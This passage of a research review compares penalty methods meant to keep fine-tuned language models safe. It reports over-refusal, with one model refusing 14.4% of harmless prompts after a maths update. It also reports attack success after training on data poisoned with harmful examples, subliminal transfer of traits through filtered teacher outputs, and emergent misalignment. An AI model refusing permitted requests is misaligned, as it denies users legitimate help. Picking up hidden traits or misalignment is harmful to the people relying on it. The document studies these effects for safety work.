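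With EWC, attack success was still 44.8% on maths. On code it fell to 8.7%, but accuracy fell by more than half. The penalty may have been too weak for maths and too strong for code. The paper reports one setting per method and doesn't give the strength of either penalty, so its results don't show how attack success and accuracy change with penalty strength. A weaker EWC penalty might have preserved much more accuracy on code.

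Some of the gaps are also small for the size of the tests. Each maths score comes from 500 problems, which gives a standard error of nearly two points, so DER's lead of 1.6 points over Learning without Forgetting could be chance. EWC's loss on code is less likely to be chance, because the EWC model solved 14 of the 164 problems and the plainly trained model solved 34.

The tables don't include accuracy before the update, so it is hard to judge how much new learning the penalties prevented. Learning without Forgetting kept only about a third of the new learning if the safety-trained model could already solve 18% of the maths problems, but more than three-quarters if it started at 5%. The effect also varied between models. In a maths test on Mistral-7B, Learning without Forgetting lowered accuracy from 49.8% to 36.6%, while DER lowered it only to 48.2%.

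Alssum and colleagues then replaced part of the maths data with harmful examples. When these made up 20% of the data, attack success was 55.6% with Learning without Forgetting and 3.5% with DER. They attribute Learning without Forgetting's failure to the fact that a teacher is hard to match on data very unlike what it was trained on. The method also faces a more direct conflict because it has no safety prompts of its own. On the harmful examples, the task loss trains the model to answer while the penalty trains it to refuse. DER has a separate set of prompts on which nothing opposes refusal.

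The sudden failure at 20% needs checking, however. With 10% harmful data, the reported attack success rates for Learning without Forgetting are 2.7% on maths, 2.1% on reviews and 4.3% on code, identical to those with clean data. The accuracy figures for maths and reviews match too. For plain training, going from clean data to 10% harmful data raised the attack success rate on reviews from 6.2% to 78.3%. These matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, so someone may have copied one set of results into the wrong table. If the 10% figures are wrong, the method may already fail with 10% harmful data.

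A model that stays safe can also refuse too many harmless prompts, which neither column of the table measures. After the maths update with 10% harmful data, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless prompts that looked harmful, compared with 3.0% for Learning without Forgetting and 1.3% for plain training. Alssum and colleagues suggest that repeated training on safety data makes a model oversensitive to such prompts. They found that cutting DER's stored examples from 250 to 50 raised attack success only from 2.3% to 3.5%, so a smaller store might be a reasonable compromise, but they didn't report whether it reduced the needless refusals.

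### Why some tasks cost more than others

Kaczér and colleagues also tested a KL penalty with a strength of 0.1 on harmless tasks. In one, they changed the meaning of arithmetic symbols. For example, if plus and times are swapped, 4 + 2 equals 8. In another, the model answered questions about passages in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. For the last row of the table, they trained a smaller Qwen model, with 3 billion parameters, on GSM8K using reinforcement learning. The table shows accuracy in percent.

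| Task | Before training | Trained without KL | Trained with KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with ordinary symbols | 40.8 | 37.0 | 48.2 |
| Plus and times swapped | 0.0 | 30.0 | 0.0 |
| Minus and divide swapped as well | 1.0 | 34.3 | 1.0 |
| All four symbols reassigned in a cycle | 0.0 | 37.7 | 0.0 |
| Faroese questions | 0.0 | 41.6 | 44.6 |
| Maths by reinforcement learning | 66.3 | 90.7 | 87.7 |

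Accuracy before training doesn't explain the pattern, because the model started at zero on both the Faroese questions and the swapped symbols. The pattern probably depends on how much probability the reference gives to the correct answers. For 4 + 2, the reference gives almost all its probability to 6 and almost none to 8, the correct answer under the swapped symbols. The Faroese answers are short extracts from a passage in the prompt, so the reference may well give those words a fair probability, even if it never produces the exact answer on its own. In maths, the model already got two-thirds of the problems right. This explanation fits the results, but it remains untested because Kaczér and colleagues didn't measure these probabilities.

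When a KL-regularized reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, the exact solution with a β of 0.1 multiplies the reference model's odds of answering correctly by e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The best policy under the penalty is then right 99.6% of the time if the reference is right 1% of the time, but only 2.2% of the time if the reference is right one time in a million. The same penalty strength can therefore barely limit learning on a wide range of tasks and make a few others nearly impossible to learn.

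Supervised training works a little differently. Adding a forward KL penalty of strength λ gives the same solution as training on a blend of one part correct answer and λ parts reference prediction. If the reference gives the correct token a probability p, the best fit gives it

(1 + λp) / (1 + λ)

Suppose the new data always has the same next token in a given context, and the frozen reference gives that token probability p. If training minimizes cross-entropy plus λ times the forward KL divergence, KL(reference‖model), the optimal probability for the token is (1 + λp)/(1 + λ). At λ = 10, this is 9% when p is zero and 91% when p is 0.9. At λ = 0.1, it is at least 91% for any p. With reverse KL at λ = 0.1, a token that the reference gives a probability of one in a million would still reach about 69%.

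By this reckoning, a strength of 0.1 should have made the swapped symbols harder to learn without preventing the model from learning them at all. Errors do compound over an answer with many tokens, but the penalized model scored exactly the same as before training. That suggests the penalty was much stronger in practice than 0.1 implies, as it would be if the training code summed KL over all tokens but averaged the task loss. Kaczér and colleagues tested the swapped symbols at only one strength, so it's unclear whether the model could have learned them at 0.03, which reduced learning so little on the insecure code.

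In reinforcement learning, accuracy fell from 87.7% at a penalty strength of 0.1 to 78.3% at 0.3 and 61.3% at 1.0. At 0.1, the penalty lowered accuracy by three points, which is within the variation between runs. At 1.0, the model ended below its starting accuracy of 66.3%, and its average reward fell too. This can't happen at the true optimum, because staying at the reference would score better. At high strengths, the penalty must have disrupted training, perhaps through noise in its estimated gradient.

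How much a penalty limits new learning also depends on the prompts it is applied to. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) used a KL strength of 10, and the model could still learn the new task. The penalty applied to earlier data, or to text the model had generated to stand in for it, where the new task doesn't call for different answers. It led to slightly less forgetting than ordinary training on the same replayed text.

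Distance from the reference might also explain why two studies of Qwen models disagree about reverse KL in supervised fine-tuning. Riemer and colleagues found penalty strengths that greatly reduced forgetting without harming the new task. *Towards Continual Learning* found that weak penalties failed to prevent forgetting and stronger ones blocked new learning without preserving old abilities. Riemer and colleagues trained on tasks such as simplifying articles and writing headlines, where the model's own answers were probably close to the training answers. The other study used long reasoning traces written by different models, which the reference would be unlikely to produce.

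*Towards Continual Learning* proposes restricting the update instead of penalizing it. Its method, Subspace Tuning, splits each weight matrix into directions ordered by how strongly the matrix amplifies signals along them, and lets training change only the weakest 1%. Across model sizes and training methods, this reduced the KL from the original model on ordinary text by half to three quarters. Recomputing the directions every ten steps raised accuracy on the new tasks to that of unrestricted training but lowered scores on older abilities by another three to five points, a tradeoff similar to that of a rolling reference. The older abilities tested were general ones such as coding and following instructions, so the effect on refusals is unknown.

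### Choosing and scheduling the strength

With a constant penalty strength, the model moves until going further would increase the penalty more than it reduces the task loss. In the earlier example of a squared-distance penalty, the model moves a distance of g/(2λ), where g is the slope of the task loss. If the next task has twice the slope, the model moves twice as far, and the squared distance is four times as large. A strength that worked for one update can therefore allow much more drift in the next.

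An adaptive penalty sets a target distance from the reference and varies λ to reach it. Every few steps, the trainer measures the KL from the reference and raises λ if the KL is above the target or lowers λ if it is below. In the example, doubling the slope would double λ and leave the distance unchanged. This makes the drift from each update more predictable, which is useful over many cycles if the reference is fixed. However, a task like the swapped symbols may require more KL than the target allows, and the trainer would keep raising λ until learning stopped. On an easy task, the trainer keeps lowering λ because the model is under its target, even though the task doesn't require the extra freedom.

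The penalty's strength can also follow a fixed schedule. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, tested several schedules as a defence against subliminal learning, in which a model trained on another model's outputs picks up traits with no apparent connection to the content of those outputs. They told a teacher model to love a certain animal, had it write solutions to maths problems, and removed any solution that mentioned the animal. They then trained a copy of the teacher's base model on the rest and measured how likely it was to name that animal as its favourite.

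Liminal training holds a forward KL penalty at full strength for the first of three passes over the data, then reduces it steadily to zero. Averaged over five models and eight animals, the probability of naming the teacher's animal rose by 3.3 percentage points with ordinary training and by 0.9 with the penalty. Maths accuracy rose by 23.0 and 22.2 points respectively, but results varied a lot. With the penalty, Llama-3-8B's maths accuracy was about seven points lower than with ordinary training, while Qwen2.5-7B's was slightly higher. Some traits were still passed on despite the penalty. Gemma's preference for wolves rose from 3% to 57% with ordinary training and reached 23% with liminal training.

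The comparison of schedules used a more visible trait, the habit of replying in French. A teacher solved maths problems in French, and the trained model then answered questions in English. The aim was for the model to learn the maths without picking up the habit. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, in percent.

| KL penalty | Replies in French, averaged over training | Maths accuracy |
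|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 5.5 | 29.3 |
| None | 74.6 | 59.1 |
| Constant | 4.3 | 38.2 |
| Rising from zero | 4.3 | 41.2 |
| Last pass only | 39.1 | 42.0 |
| Full for one pass, then falling | 5.5 | 51.8 |
| Falling throughout | 5.5 | 53.0 |
| First pass only | 7.3 | 56.4 |

The constant penalty kept about 30% of the maths gain, while the penalty applied only in the first pass kept about 91%. That comparison isn't quite fair, since the constant penalty applied for three times as long. The first-pass and last-pass penalties are fairer to compare because they had the same strength and duration, and the first-pass penalty gave much higher accuracy. The difference in French replies is harder to interpret because the figure is an average over all of training, so the last-pass result includes two passes before the penalty began.

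In the animal experiments, Yanagisawa and colleagues also tried constant penalty strengths from 0.0001 to 10. As they weakened the penalty, maths accuracy recovered before the unwanted trait returned, so moderate strengths gave a good compromise. Liminal training and the first-pass penalty gave a better compromise than any constant strength, and the late schedules gave a worse one. This is good evidence that the timing of the penalty matters as well as its total amount, although the team could not explain why.

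Assuming that a decaying schedule also protects alignment would be risky. Both early schedules end with little or no penalty, and emergent misalignment returned under that condition in earlier work that Kaczér and colleagues cite. Yanagisawa and colleagues tried to study misalignment as a hidden trait but could not reliably produce it in these models. Until someone tests this, it seems safer to keep some penalty on alignment prompts until training ends and relax only the part measured on the new task's prompts.

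### When the pull helps a model learn

Penalties sometimes improve learning. A KL penalty raised accuracy on the Faroese questions by three points, and L2-SP beat weight decay in the experiments with photographs. Riemer and colleagues suggest that a KL penalty stops a model from relying on accidental features of the prompt, such as its exact phrasing. They argue that the KL from the reference is an upper bound on how much information the model's output carries about the prompt, so lowering the KL limits that information.

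The argument can't be right as stated, because a model identical to the reference has a KL of zero, yet its answers still depend heavily on the prompt. The bound requires a comparison distribution that is the same for every prompt, but the reference's predictions change with the prompt. The penalty does discourage new ways of depending on the prompt, many of which would be accidental with a small dataset. This weaker version of the argument could still explain the gains.

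Another benefit might appear only after many updates. Neural networks that train for a long time on changing data can become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. It differs from forgetting, since a network can remember its old tasks and still learn the next one poorly.

Language models can also lose plasticity. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in turn, with five billion tokens of each. After every cycle of eight, they trained a copy of each model on Vietnamese to see how quickly it learned, then discarded the copy. The two smallest models got worse at learning Vietnamese right after the first cycle, and a model with 83 million parameters got worse after the seventh. The largest model learned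 slightly faster at first, but then it got worse too. The decline began later in larger models, but the delay grew more slowly than model size.

Seven cycles amount to 280 billion tokens, so a chat model with billions of weights is unlikely to show this after a few small updates. It is a greater concern for a model retrained several times a day for years.

Kumar, Marklund and Van Roy (2023), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization*, found that a pull toward a network's initial weights can prevent much of the loss of plasticity. Their method, L2 Init, uses the same formula as L2-SP but pulls toward the random weights the network had before any training. When a weight stops affecting the training loss, the penalty returns it to its initial value, where a later task can use it again. Ordinary weight decay would pull the weight to zero, which tends to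 leave the network with fewer independent features.

"Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization" tested small image networks on five long series of tasks, one of which reshuffled the pixels of handwritten digits 500 times. L2 Init, which pulls the weights toward their initial values, was among the three best methods on all five, while weight decay worked well on only two. Pulling toward a fresh random sample of weights at every step did much worse than L2 Init. A fixed target therefore seems to matter here as well, for reasons unrelated to preserving behaviour.

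Later work supports the result but questions whether the exact weights matter. *Same accuracy, twice as fast* (2025) used L2 Init on a larger image network that continued training as new classes arrived. The penalty sped up learning, and results were similar across a wide range of penalty strengths. *Learning Continually by Spectral Regularization* (2024) argues that L2 Init may tie the weights to one random sample. Its method instead penalizes a layer when the largest factor by which it can stretch an input moves away from one. This aims to keep the network trainable without holding it near any particular set of weights.

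An aligned reference, unlike a random starting point, has already been through pretraining and alignment, so a pull toward it could at best preserve whatever ability to learn it still has. That might be enough, since developers choose the reference partly because it is a good base for further training. If so, a fixed reference would hinder new learning less over a long series of updates than single-update experiments suggest, because the unpenalized model would slowly become worse at learning. A rolling reference would offer less of this benefit because its target moves with the weights. However, Kumar and colleagues set forgetting aside, and they contrast their method with EWC, which pulls toward trained weights to remember old tasks. Whether one penalty can both preserve refusals and keep a language model able to learn is still an open question.
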